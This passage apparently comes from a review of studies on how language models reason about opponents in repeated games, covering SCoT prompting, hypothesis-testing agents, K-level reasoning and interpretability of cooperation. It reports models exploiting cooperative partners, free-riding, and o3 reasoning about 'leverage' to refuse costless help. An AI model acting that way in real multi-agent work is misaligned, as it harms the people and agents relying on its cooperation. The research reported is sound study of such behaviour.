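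Sohail and colleagues compared the three rules with a reference player that works with a fixed probability and ignores the history. They call this the mixed-equilibrium model and put the employee's equilibrium rate of working at 50%. Their formula for *Q* implies 20%, the rate at which the employer does equally well by inspecting or not inspecting. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison, because they fitted the reference player's rate to each participant's choices.

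### Which rule fitted which model

The researchers ranked the rules by how well each would predict choices outside the data used to fit it.

| Player | Best rule, normal prompt | Best rule, SCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None beat the reference | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | not tested |
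| People | Influence play | not applicable |

For Gemini with SCoT, influence play fit the choices better than the reference by 1,270 points of log-likelihood (standard error 51). For people, the difference was only 60 points (standard error 26). Even the best-fitting rules left much unexplained. Their scores correspond to an average probability of about 70% for the choices that DeepSeek and Gemini made with SCoT, and about 55% for those of GPT-4.1 and people, compared with 50% for guessing.

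A rule can also rank first and still describe a player badly. To check for this, Sohail and colleagues used each top-ranked rule to simulate new games. The reinforcement learner fitted to DeepSeek worked in 66% of simulated trials, while DeepSeek worked in 1% of its actual trials. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 5%. Neither model was learning much from its payoffs under the normal prompt, and "always shirk" describes both better than the top-ranked rule does.

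The simulations came much closer for the SCoT versions. They reproduced GPT-4.1's rate of working, rate of switching and payoff, and two of these three for Gemini and DeepSeek. But the payoff test was lenient, allowing an error of five percentage points in the share of trials won, which is almost as large as GPT-4.1's advantage over a coin toss. The simulated GPT-4.1 won 52% of trials and the real one 56%, so influence play accounts for less than half of that advantage.

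### What a fitted rule says about reasoning

A good fit shows that a model's choices depend on the history roughly as the rule describes, but the model may not be estimating *P* or *Q*, since other processes could produce the same choices.

Simple alternation is one such process. Influence play was the only candidate in which a player's last move makes it more likely to choose the other option next, whatever the result. GPT-4.1 switched in 70% of trials with SCoT, so a habit of switching would by itself favour influence play over the other candidates. The comparison did not include a rule for habitual switching.

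Researchers can check the interpretation more easily in people, who differ from one another. Among Hsieh and colleagues' 122 participants, those with a higher *κ* tended to earn more (correlation 0.52), and the researchers could also ask participants whether they had tried to influence their opponent. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one language model with the same prompt behave too much alike for this comparison between players to work.

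The SCoT result is also partly due to the prompt. When a model is told to predict its opponent's move and respond to it, its choices may well fit a prediction-based rule because it followed the instruction. GPT-5's result is more informative because influence play fitted its choices without that instruction. However, simulations based on influence play switched too rarely, in 43% of trials compared with GPT-5's actual 53%.

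### Adapting to opponents in rock-paper-scissors

In the same study, SCoT helped much less in rock-paper-scissors. DeepSeek and GPT-5 played 40 rounds against an algorithm set to one of three levels. At level 0 it followed the frequencies of its own past moves, at level 1 it tried to beat a level 0 player, and at level 2 it accounted for opponents who might also be thinking ahead.

With the SCoT prompt, DeepSeek's score per round fell by 0.12 points for each step up in the opponent's level, compared with 0.23 without it. Its overall score did not detectably change, so the prompt probably helped DeepSeek against the most sophisticated opponent and hurt it against the simplest.

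The fitted rule became simpler with SCoT, the opposite of what happened in the inspection game. Without the prompt, DeepSeek's choices best fitted a rule that estimates the opponent's level and replies one level higher, but with it they best fitted fictitious play. Perhaps a model that has to state the opponent's next move no longer estimates what kind of opponent it faces. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the prompt is too vague for smaller models in this game. Without SCoT, GPT-5 outscored people at every level and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated.

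Earlier reasoning models had more trouble. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models with people in rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their prompt told the models to think and give a reason for each choice, but didn't ask them to predict the opponent's moves.

Two of the opponents in rock-paper-scissors were simple bots that each followed a rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The "win-stay" bot repeated a winning move, and after a loss chose the move that beats its last one. The "lose-stay" bot repeated a losing move, and after a win chose the move that its last one had beaten. The table shows each player's average point lead over the bot.

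| Player | Against the win-stay bot | Against the lose-stay bot |
|---|---|---|
| People | +6.3 | +24.7 |
| GPT-4o | +36.0 | −23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.7 | −15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| o1 | +24.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +15.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | +18.0 | +13.3 |

After a loss, the models tended to choose the move that would have won the previous round, which could explain much of this pattern. Suppose a model loses with scissors against rock and so plays paper next. Paper beats the win-stay bot, which usually repeats rock, but loses to the lose-stay bot, which usually switches to scissors. The model then plays rock, the lose-stay bot switches to paper, and the model loses again. Good scores against the win-stay bot therefore don't show that a model had worked out its opponent. People did adapt to the lose-stay bot, becoming much more likely to repeat a winning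 move against it.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do well when a game has a clear solution but struggle when they must adapt to an opponent. The results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 support this, but Claude 3.7 also reasoned at length and beat both bots. Each model played each bot only three times, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected in more than 90% of rounds under every condition. Defecting in every round is the equilibrium when the game lasts a known number of rounds. When another round may always follow, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is high enough, which means above about 54% with this experiment's payoffs. People cooperated in 9% of rounds when that chance was zero, 27% when it was 50% and 38% when it was 75%. The six models averaged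 33%, 38% and 38%, so their cooperation barely changed with the chance of another round.

Newer models adapt much better, at least in rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 played 300-round games against 15 bots. Their prompts were based on the instructions that 411 people had received in an earlier experiment. The frontier models won more often than people did, and against more complex bots.

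Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled the opponent in more detail than the one for people. It also took account of what other moves would have earned. The researchers caution that such programs may not match the process that produced the choices.

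## Agents that form and test hypotheses about a partner's strategy

SCoT prompting has the model make one forecast each round but does not have it check earlier forecasts against what the partner did. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent around GPT-4, called Hypothetical Minds, that does this checking. It writes guesses about the partner's strategy in plain language, such as "always plays rock", uses each guess to predict the next move, and acts on a guess that has predicted well. The researchers tested it in Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for studying how agents interact.

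### How the agent scores a hypothesis

In the suite's matrix games, which have payoff tables like those given earlier, the agent goes through five steps after each encounter:

1. The model works out what the partner played. It never sees the partner's choice directly, so it infers the choice from its own move and reward.
2. The program compares that move with what each stored hypothesis predicted, and updates the scores.
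3. If no hypothesis has passed a set threshold, the model writes a new one. Its prompt contains the history of play and the best hypotheses so far, which it can refine or repeat.
4. The model predicts the partner's next move from each of the five best hypotheses and from the newest one. If a hypothesis has passed the threshold, the model uses only that one.
5. The model chooses its reply to the prediction from the hypothesis that passed, or from the newest hypothesis if none has.

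Each hypothesis has a score *V*, which starts at zero and changes after every prediction:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The learning rate *α* is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7. The formula has the same form as the reinforcement-learning rule fitted to the inspection game, but it rates hypotheses instead of moves.

A new hypothesis needs four correct predictions in a row to pass, as its score rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers the score to 0.23. A hypothesis with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.4 after one wrong prediction and needs two more correct predictions to pass again. This lets the agent react quickly when a partner changes strategy, but it also makes the agent drop a correct hypothesis after a single random move by the partner.

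### An example with a partner that copies

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the partner opens with rock and then copies the agent's previous move. The model writes three hypotheses in turn:

- **A:** the partner always plays rock.
- **B:** the partner plays the move that beats its own last move.
- **C:** the partner copies the agent's last move.

| Round | Hypothesis in use | Agent | Partner | Result | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
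|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Paper | Rock | Win | 0 (new) | | |
| 2 | A, predicts rock | Paper | Paper | Tie | −0.30 | 0 (new) | |
| 3 | B, predicts scissors | Rock | Paper | Loss | −0.51 | −0.30 | 0 (new) |
| 4 | C, predicts rock | Paper | Rock | Win | −0.06 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | C, predicts paper | Scissors | Paper | Win | −0.34 | −0.06 | 0.51 |

If the model keeps repeating C, the agent wins every round from round 4, and C passes the threshold after round 7.

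B is wrong, but its score starts to recover in round 5. To keep beating a copier, the agent has to move from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. The copier follows one round behind, so each of its moves beats its own last one, as B predicts. B and C therefore make the same predictions for as long as the agent keeps winning. A high score shows only that a hypothesis predicts well under the agent's current pattern of play, and the hypothesis could fail if the agent changed that pattern.

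GPT-4o did much worse against a real copying program. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) had Hypothetical Minds play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of seven bots, which followed their rules 90% of the time. With GPT-4o, the agent won less often against the copying bot than random play would have. It often concluded that the bot was playing the move that beat the agent's last one. An agent that makes this mistake after playing rock expects paper, plays scissors and loses to the bot's rock. The same agent running on Llama 3 did well above chance. GPT-4o also did well above chance when it chose a move without writing any reasoning, though the margin is unstated.

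### Results in competitive games

In Running With Scissors, Melting Pot's version of rock-paper-scissors, two players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors. When they meet, each player's reward depends on what both have collected, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other GPT-4 agents. ReAct reasons in writing before acting, and Reflexion also reviews how its last plan turned out. PlanReAct makes a general plan first and differs from Hypothetical Minds only in that it forms no hypotheses about the partner. The researchers also included OPRE, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives each agent's average reward per episode, taken over five episodes for the language-model agents.

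| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 0.2 |
| Always paper | 59.6 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 63.8 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 29.0 | −0.3 |
| Beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | −3.5 | 21.1 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Average over all nine partners | 44.9 | 16.7 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 0.0 |

Hypothetical Minds had the highest average against every partner, but its lead was largest against partners that never changed their move. Against the partner that always beat the agent's last move, it led PlanReAct by only 2 points, with a standard error of about 5 on each average. In a version with seven opponents, the agent kept separate hypotheses about each and came first against six of eight populations.

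The researchers also removed the testing, so the agent wrote a new hypothesis after each encounter without scoring it, and its rewards fell. GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not consistently. Keeping old hypotheses mattered most against difficult partners, such as the one that played whatever would beat the agent's last move. Keeping a few restored most of the benefit, and keeping more than three added little. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the agent's lead, because an episode cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds and $8 with Reflexion, which scored far lower.

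Testing hypotheses can't help if the model never generates the right one. In the later rock-paper-scissors study, Hypothetical Minds won 74% to 77% of rounds against the simple bots whose strategies it could work out, but did only modestly better than chance against two bots whose next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. When the researchers gave it a description of the bot's true strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. It did nearly as well when it had to choose from a list of all seven strategies. A hint to watch how the bot's moves depended on the last result raised its win rates against the two difficult bots to 67% and 72%, while keeping more hypotheses or making the model's guesses more random didn't help.

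### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma uses the same kind of map. Two players who fully cooperate earn 3 points each per encounter, and two who fully defect earn 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Several partners play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct | ReAct | OPRE |
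|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
| Usually defects | 21.9 | 22.1 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 33.9 | 42.2 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Cooperates at first, then defects | 20.9 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Average over all ten partners | 40.8 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

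Hypothetical Minds beat ReAct by less than 2 points on average across all ten partners, compared with nearly 37 in Running With Scissors. Its clearest gains came with partners that reacted to its play. It cooperated more consistently with tit-for-tat than the other language-model agents did, and sometimes forgave a defection, which avoided long runs of retaliation. With partners that cooperated only after being punished, it defected first and then switched to cooperating.

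A hypothesis such as "plays tit-for-tat" helps here because it predicts how the partner will respond to a defection. The prompt also told the model to consider how its own play affected the partner's strategy over time, so the cooperation did not come from the hypotheses alone. When a partner cooperated at first and later defected, Hypothetical Minds did worse than all three other language-model agents.

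OPRE had the highest average reward without using any verbal hypotheses. Cross and colleagues suggest that it collected resources more efficiently, while GPT-4 often crossed the map for resources it could have found nearby. The rewards therefore depend on navigation as well as on inferring a partner's strategy, which makes them hard to compare with scores from games that use only a payoff table.

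### K-level reasoning

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the forecast by accounting for the other players' forecasts. At level 1, the model chooses without predicting anyone's move. At level 2, it predicts what level-1 players would do and responds to that. At level 3, it predicts the moves of level-2 players, so it first has to work out what those players expect.

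The method uses a recursive program that starts a new session for each other player, gives the model that player's public record and has it choose as that player would. The program then adds the answer to the prompt for the level above. The number of calls grows with the number of players and levels.

The researchers tested this method with GPT-4 in two games of up to ten rounds, in which one player used it against four opponents. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and the number closest to 80% of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 40, and a player who expects everyone else to guess 40 should guess about 32. In the auction game, five residents of a town in a drought bid each day for enough water for one person, and anyone who goes without for too long is eliminated.

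| Method | Guessing game, rounds won | Auction, average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16% | 6.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 7.4 |
| Prediction before choice, in one session | 40% | 6.2 |
| K-level reasoning, level 2 | 65% | 9.0 |

The third method closely resembles SCoT. It did no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in the guessing game, and slightly worse than answering directly in the auction. Telling agents to predict the others' moves was therefore not enough in these games.

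Level 2 did much better, but it also looks only one step ahead, because the simulated opponents make no predictions of their own. The difference is that the model makes the forecast by taking the other player's place in a separate session. Its forecasts in the guessing game were more accurate from the first round. The main result is therefore better evidence for improving the forecast than for looking more steps ahead. Level 2 used about four times as many tokens in the guessing game as the single-session prediction did.

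### Whether deeper prediction helps

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning depth by comparing level 3 with level 2. Against level-2 opponents, the level-3 player won the guessing game 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the level-2 player, and survived an average of 8.3 rounds in the auction, compared with 6.8. Against opponents that answered directly, the win rate was lower at level 3 (77%) than at level 2 (82%), and average survival was 9.4 rounds at both levels. With only ten repetitions of each game, the small differences in win rate could easily be chance. The researchers' explanation is that a player benefits from reasoning one step further than its opponents but may gain nothing from going beyond that.

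In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two level-1 players cooperated in all ten games, and two level-3 players defected in all ten. The researchers count the level-3 result as an improvement because mutual defection is the equilibrium, although the level-3 players earned less.

In coordination games, two agents that each predict one step ahead can repeatedly fail to match if they remember only the previous round, according to *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). After a mismatch, each assumes that the other will switch, so both keep their choice and miss again. Either agent would have coordinated with a partner that did switch. The paper's adaptive agent adjusts its depth of prediction to its partner during play.

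It can also be hard to tell how deeply a player is reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, criticize a negotiation game in which K-level reasoning had won 59% of the time. In a simplified version, suppose a player who makes no predictions claims six of ten items. The best reply is to claim the other four, and the best reply to that is to claim six again. A player reasoning two steps deep therefore makes the same claim as one who makes no predictions.

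To avoid this, Zhang and Sarkar designed games in which every depth of reasoning up to at least nine leads to a different move. In one, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent. Starting from 70, each step lowers the best choice by 2.

Four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, faced opponents that reasoned up to nine levels deep. The models stayed accurate when the prompt described the opponent's depth. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, and they rarely chose the wrong reply to a move they had predicted. Accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves, though the size of the drop varied between games. Newer models may thus have largely overcome GPT-4's difficulty with deep reasoning, but they still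 had trouble judging how deeply to reason against a particular opponent.

### Newer models and the missing hypothesis

No comparable test has rerun Hypothetical Minds on the newest models, but Xie and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea on GPT-5.4, a much later model than GPT-4. Their longer hide-and-seek prompt asked the model to name the opponent's strategy before choosing a move, but they did not score the strategies it named. Against an opponent that modelled how its rival was learning, GPT-5.4's win rate as the hider was about 9 percentage points higher with this prompt than with one that asked only for a move. Its win rate as the seeker was about 2 points higher, which could be chance.

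Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, did much worse with the same format against an opponent that repeated winning moves and switched after losing ones. Its win rate fell by 27 percentage points as the seeker and 32 as the hider. The hider's instructions in the longer prompt were ambiguous, so the format may not have caused all of that drop.

GPT-5.4 improved much more when the researchers told it what the opponent expected it to do. In 54 decisions from recorded games, it chose the best available move 96% of the time, up from 67% without that information. When it had to estimate the opponent's expectations itself, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. GPT-4o had similarly done well in rock-paper-scissors once it had the right description of the bot.

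Smaller open models may also fail to use information they encode internally. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, including in repeated games with two options. They trained simple statistical models to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language models' internal activity. These estimates were more accurate than the language models' stated estimates, and the best replies to them would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Yet adding estimates to the prompt did not reliably improve play. The models had to answer with a single letter, whereas Hypothetical Minds lets the model reason from its hypothesis to a reply.

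Kang's strategy-guessing method avoids part of this difficulty because a program works out the reply. Kang's agent also draws its hypothesis at random, favouring those that fit the history better, whereas Hypothetical Minds acts on the best-scoring hypothesis that has passed its threshold. Kang proves that such randomly drawing agents eventually play close to an equilibrium if they initially give the partner's true strategy some probability. Kang's prompts met much of that condition by listing possible strategies.

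## Why a correct prediction can lead to defection

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the player predicts. With the payoffs given earlier, if the partner cooperates with probability *p*, defecting yields an expected 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p* points, and cooperating yields 8*p*. Defecting is better by 5 − 3*p*, which is always at least 2 points. The small rise in mutual cooperation under SCoT in the human trial was therefore unexpected.

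### When repetition changes the answer

Cooperation can pay if it affects later rounds. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the player first defects and then defects for good. After each round there is a probability *δ* of another one. A player who always cooperates expects 8/(1 − *δ*) points in total. A player who always defects gets 10 points in the first round and 5 in each later one, for an expected total of 10 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

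8 ≥ 10(1 − *δ*) + 5*δ*,

which means when *δ* is at least 0.4. If the chance of another round is 70%, for example, cooperating is worth 26.7 points and defecting 21.7.

To decide whether to defect, a player needs to predict how its partner will respond to defection, as well as the partner's next move. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, a grim-trigger partner and one that always cooperates will both cooperate in round six. But defecting earns 10 points in every round against the unconditional cooperator, and only once against grim trigger, which defects in every later round. Prompting an agent to predict the partner's strategy can reveal this difference, which a prediction of the next move alone leaves out.

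The player can't easily find out which kind of partner it has. Both kinds behave identically as long as the player cooperates, and defecting once to test the partner ends cooperation for good if the partner plays grim trigger.

### GPT-4 and a partner that defects once

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, then defected in the remaining nine, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. Defecting after round 1 therefore earned GPT-4 18 more points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54. When the researchers changed the letters and units in the prompt, mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in every version except two that gave the payoffs in coins.

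With a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although defecting would have earned 100, so it was not playing the best response from the start.

The researchers then told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, for 95 points. It had a correct forecast of the whole game, in which the partner's moves did not depend on its own, so defecting every round scored the most. It is less clear which part of the description changed GPT-4's play. The promise of cooperation may have led GPT-4 to exploit its partner, or the mention of a defection may have been enough, since a single defection had already ended GPT-4's cooperation in the original game. Telling GPT-4 that its partner would always cooperate would have separated the two explanations.

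Telling GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes had the opposite effect, and it began to cooperate again after a defection. The researchers borrowed the idea from experiments on people, who also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes, although those experiments used games without a fixed end.

The sentence about mistakes does not change the payoffs of a single round. A partner who defected by accident is more likely to cooperate next time, but defecting against a cooperator still earns 2 points more. The sentence could have changed how GPT-4 expected its partner to respond, because a partner who slipped may still reward cooperation. GPT-4 could also have read it as a hint to be forgiving. The second explanation seems more likely, because GPT-4 ignored both the last round and the stated chance of continuing, which should matter to a player concerned with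 future responses.

### Following a model's beliefs sentence by sentence

The tests on GPT-4 compare what it was told with what it did. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked at the steps in between. They had a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. Each game lasted thirty rounds, but the prompt left this out and gave the chance of another round as 70%. It also included the last ten rounds of history and an instruction, close to SCoT, to think step by step about what the opponent was likely to do and what would best serve the model's own long-run interest.

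In each round, mutual cooperation earned both players 3 points and mutual defection earned them 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the expected total is 10 points for always cooperating, 7.3 for always defecting, and 9.8 for alternating between defection and cooperation. Cooperating throughout was therefore the best of the three strategies, but only slightly better than exploiting the partner every other round.

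To track the model's belief about its opponent and its own intended move, the researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was playing, and whether the model itself would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer.

In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected from round 8 onwards. In round 14 of a game against the same kind of partner, it first restated the prompt for about ten sentences while leaning towards cooperation. It then reread the history several times. Its belief about the partner settled about halfway through its reasoning, when it wrote that the partner had cooperated regardless of the model's own moves. Within as few as five more sentences, the probability of defecting jumped, and it stayed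 high until the end.

Across all games with this partner, the model gave the correct strategy an average probability of 65% in the first ten rounds, 98% in the next ten and 100% in the last ten. Its probability of defecting also rose, from 60% to 92% and then 98%. The next table shows the effect of reasoning within a round. "Identified" is how often the model picked the correct strategy, and "best move" is the probability it gave to the move that would earn it the most in the long run.

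| Partner | Identified, before reasoning | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning appears to help in four cases out of five, but the best move against the first three partners is to defect. Against tit-for-tat, the best move is to cooperate, yet reasoning raised the model's probability of defecting from 29% to 65%. It therefore made the model more likely to defect against all four of these partners, which counted as an improvement wherever defection was the best move. The random partner is the clearest example, because the model seldom identified it and still played well.

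The high figure for grim trigger is misleading too. The best strategy against grim trigger is to cooperate until the first defection and defect afterwards. The model's average probability of defecting was 63% in the first ten rounds, so it tended to set off the punishment early, after which defecting was correct.

Tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, so the model's own defections led to a run of mutual defection that hid its partner's strategy. The model increasingly concluded that its partner always defected. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had the right one earlier in its reasoning. When it did identify tit-for-tat, it generally cooperated, which is good evidence that predicting a partner's response can support cooperation in a model that otherwise tends to defect.

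Some of these errors were unavoidable. If all ten rounds in the prompt show mutual defection, tit-for-tat and always-defect look the same. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once, which loses one point if the partner always defects. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation earns an expected 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.

To test whether the sentences affected one another, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions of the later text changed. In the round-14 example, removing the sentence noting the opponent's steady cooperation changed the predictions for the later sentences where the model settled on its belief. In a separate statistical analysis, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse, for every opponent. Neither test shows that planting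 a different belief would have changed the move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube say the beliefs guide the decision but are not its only cause, and propose a direct intervention as a next step.

### Cooperation that depends on two words

The small DeepSeek model leaned towards cooperation before it reasoned. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that larger models can lean towards cooperation much more strongly. In the study, four open models played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models either named a move directly, reasoned step by step first, or reasoned in a private scratchpad. The table shows how far the pair's play was from the equilibrium, where 0 means that both always defected and 2 means that both always cooperated.

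| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Private scratchpad | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

The three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered directly and mostly defected when they reasoned step by step. The prompt did not ask them to predict their partner's move, so this change did not require a forecast. Results with step-by-step reasoning varied widely between runs.

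To see where the cooperation came from, the researchers used the logit lens, which estimates what a model would answer if its processing stopped at a given layer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the estimates favoured defection for the first three-quarters of the network. The probability of cooperating then climbed to 95% near the end and fell to 39% in the final layer. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had a similar late rise but a smaller drop in the final layer, ending at 82% and 59%.

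The researchers also identified a pattern of activity in one layer of the 8B model and set its strength to twenty different values. The probability of cooperating rose steadily with the strength, from 0% to 92.5%, which shows that the pattern can control the choice in that model. The result is weaker evidence for a single circuit, because the researchers got a different pattern when they derived it again from new prompts, and adjusting that one in the same way had little effect.

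They claim that the size of the final correction matches how the models play after reasoning, but they describe Llama 3 70B as fully cooperative in that condition when their own results show that it always defected. The lens readings also come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they can't be expected to capture what the reasoning changes.

The researchers acknowledge that the original prompt also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They removed that statement and found almost no change in play, but they tested this only when models answered directly. A model that reasons step by step has more opportunity to act on the statement, so it could still account for some of the shift to defection in the second row of the table.

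Changing the names of the moves had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the larger models cooperated in only 36% to 52% of rounds when answering directly. The original words had therefore produced much of the cooperation, and a model can stop cooperating when it works through the payoffs. Akata and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling their options J and F.

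The larger models' moves depended partly on their partner's record. When any of them played the 8B model, which defected, both models soon defected almost all the time.

### Free-riding in public goods games

Public goods games extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used groups of four in which each player could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that was then doubled. A player who contributes gets back 50 of those points, and so loses 50 whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if no one does.

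GPT-4o contributed in 96% of single-round games when it answered directly. With five or six steps of reasoning, its rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Having the model reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. The researchers then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, over 100 trials each:

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed |
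|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

This reasoning was mainly about payoffs. In Li and Shirado's example, GPT-4o clarified its objective, compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting, and then allowed for uncertainty while protecting its own interest. In a single round with strangers, there is no later response to predict, and predicting their contributions would not have changed the best choice.

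The researchers also ran a ten-round version without telling the models in advance that the game would repeat. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. Its contributions rose when it played with GPT-4o, so it was taking the other agents into account.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models more reason to think about how others would react. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The table counts agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer as free-riders.

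| Model | Average contribution | Share of free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All the reasoning models gave less on average than any of the other models. One of o1-mini's explanations shows how a forecast can support free-riding. It noted that the other members had been giving about 10 tokens, predicted that they probably wouldn't give more without the threat of sanctions, and concluded that o1-mini should contribute nothing. This reasoning treated the others' contributions as fixed and left out the possibility that o1-mini's own free-riding might lead them to give less. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B wrote in one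 explanation that a large contribution could influence the rewards and punishments it received.

Llama chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and o1-mini only 28%, so o1-mini usually played in the group where nobody could punish it. The models' written explanations are weaker evidence than these choices, because an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

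Thinking about how others will respond doesn't guarantee cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines groups of agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. In its private reasoning, OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. It considered how others would react to being refused help and treated their reaction as a reason to refuse. In shared-resource games, agents that predict one another can also take more than the resource can sustain.

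### Reasoning models that cooperate

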